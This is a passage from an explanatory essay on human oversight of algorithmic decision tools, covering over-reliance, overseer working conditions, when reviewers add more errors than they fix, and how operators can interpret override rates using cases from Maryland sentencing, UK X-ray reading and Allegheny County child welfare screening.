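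De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research showing that people can rely on a system too little as well as too much. Complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, and having to answer to others reduces it. People who repeatedly see an algorithm make the same mistake trust it less, but giving them some control over it can counter this. In Maryland, some sentencing recommendations were wrong because of human error. Judges often accepted mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences but tended to discount those that were too harsh. The direction of an error may therefore affect whether anyone corrects it.

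Working conditions also affect whether overseers catch errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. In the chest X-ray study at two UK hospital trusts, agreement with the AI rose only among the readers who had no time set aside for the task. This is consistent with an effect of working conditions, but these readers also differed from the others in experience, so the study can't show which factor was responsible.

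Even an attentive overseer can do harm by rejecting correct outputs. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people regard oversight as a "panacea". Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. The share of wrong decisions after oversight is

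e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose the overseer corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 3% of right ones.

| System's own error rate | Errors the overseer misses | Errors the overseer adds | Total after oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.1% |

The same overseer reduces the errors of a system that is wrong 10% of the time but doubles the errors of one that is wrong 2% of the time. The overseer reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 7%. After a large improvement to the model, an operator might do better to have people review only the uncertain cases. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. In child welfare, an unnecessary investigation does harm, but an operator might reasonably accept several to avoid missing one case of serious abuse.

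### Reading an override rate

An operator can easily count overrides, so the override rate is a natural measure for a dashboard. Its meaning is less clear. Here are four invented systems, each of which produces 1,000 outputs:

| System and staff | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive staff | 20 | 16 | 10 | 2.6% | 4 |
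| Poor system, inattentive staff | 100 | 20 | 6 | 2.6% | 80 |
| Good system, distrustful staff | 20 | 16 | 184 | 20% | 4 |
| Very poor system, attentive staff | 230 | 190 | 10 | 20% | 40 |

A low override rate, such as 2.6%, can mean that the outputs are good or that nobody is checking them, while a high rate, such as 20%, can mean that the system is failing or that staff are rejecting good advice. Staff may also override the system for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In Allegheny County, for example, the score measures only one factor in the decision, so the county would not expect staff to follow it every time.

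The operator can distinguish the first two systems by reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs. In a sample of 100, a reviewer would typically find about eight errors with the inattentive staff and none with the attentive staff. To distinguish the two systems with high override rates, the operator should sample overridden outputs instead. Most of the overridden outputs would be right in the third system and wrong in the fourth. Both checks need a reviewer who can establish the correct answer, which is harder for a prediction about a child's future than for an X-ray.

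A low override rate is a clear warning when the operator knows roughly how often the system is wrong. If tests show that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and staff override only 10, they must be accepting at least 40 wrong outputs, even if every override was justified. The operator can tell this without knowing how attentive the staff are.

A sudden change is also worth investigating, particularly if it affects one type of case or follows a software update. Operators should compare groups of people as well, because an average for all staff and all cases could hide differences between groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that overrides worsened racial differences in Allegheny County, but they cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

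The override rate would have been a poor way to detect the fault in Allegheny County. If one mandatory label in ten was wrong, staff must have closed about 33% of the correctly labelled cases, since they closed 43% of the wrongly labelled ones and 34% of all mandatory cases. So the fault would have raised the override rate by only 1 point, from 33% to 34%. With 1,000 mandatory cases, the standard error is 1.5 points, so nobody could have distinguished the rise from chance. The overrides would not have pointed to the fault either, because about 13% of them would have involved a wrong label, compared with 10% of all mandatory cases.

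An operator can measure attention directly by planting known errors and counting how many staff catch. If they catch 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 6 points. The operator has to intercept every planted error before it affects anyone, so the method suits draft reports and old X-rays better than live emergency calls. Staff who know about the tests may also check more carefully than usual. This improves safety while the tests continue, but the results will overstate how well staff check once the tests stop.
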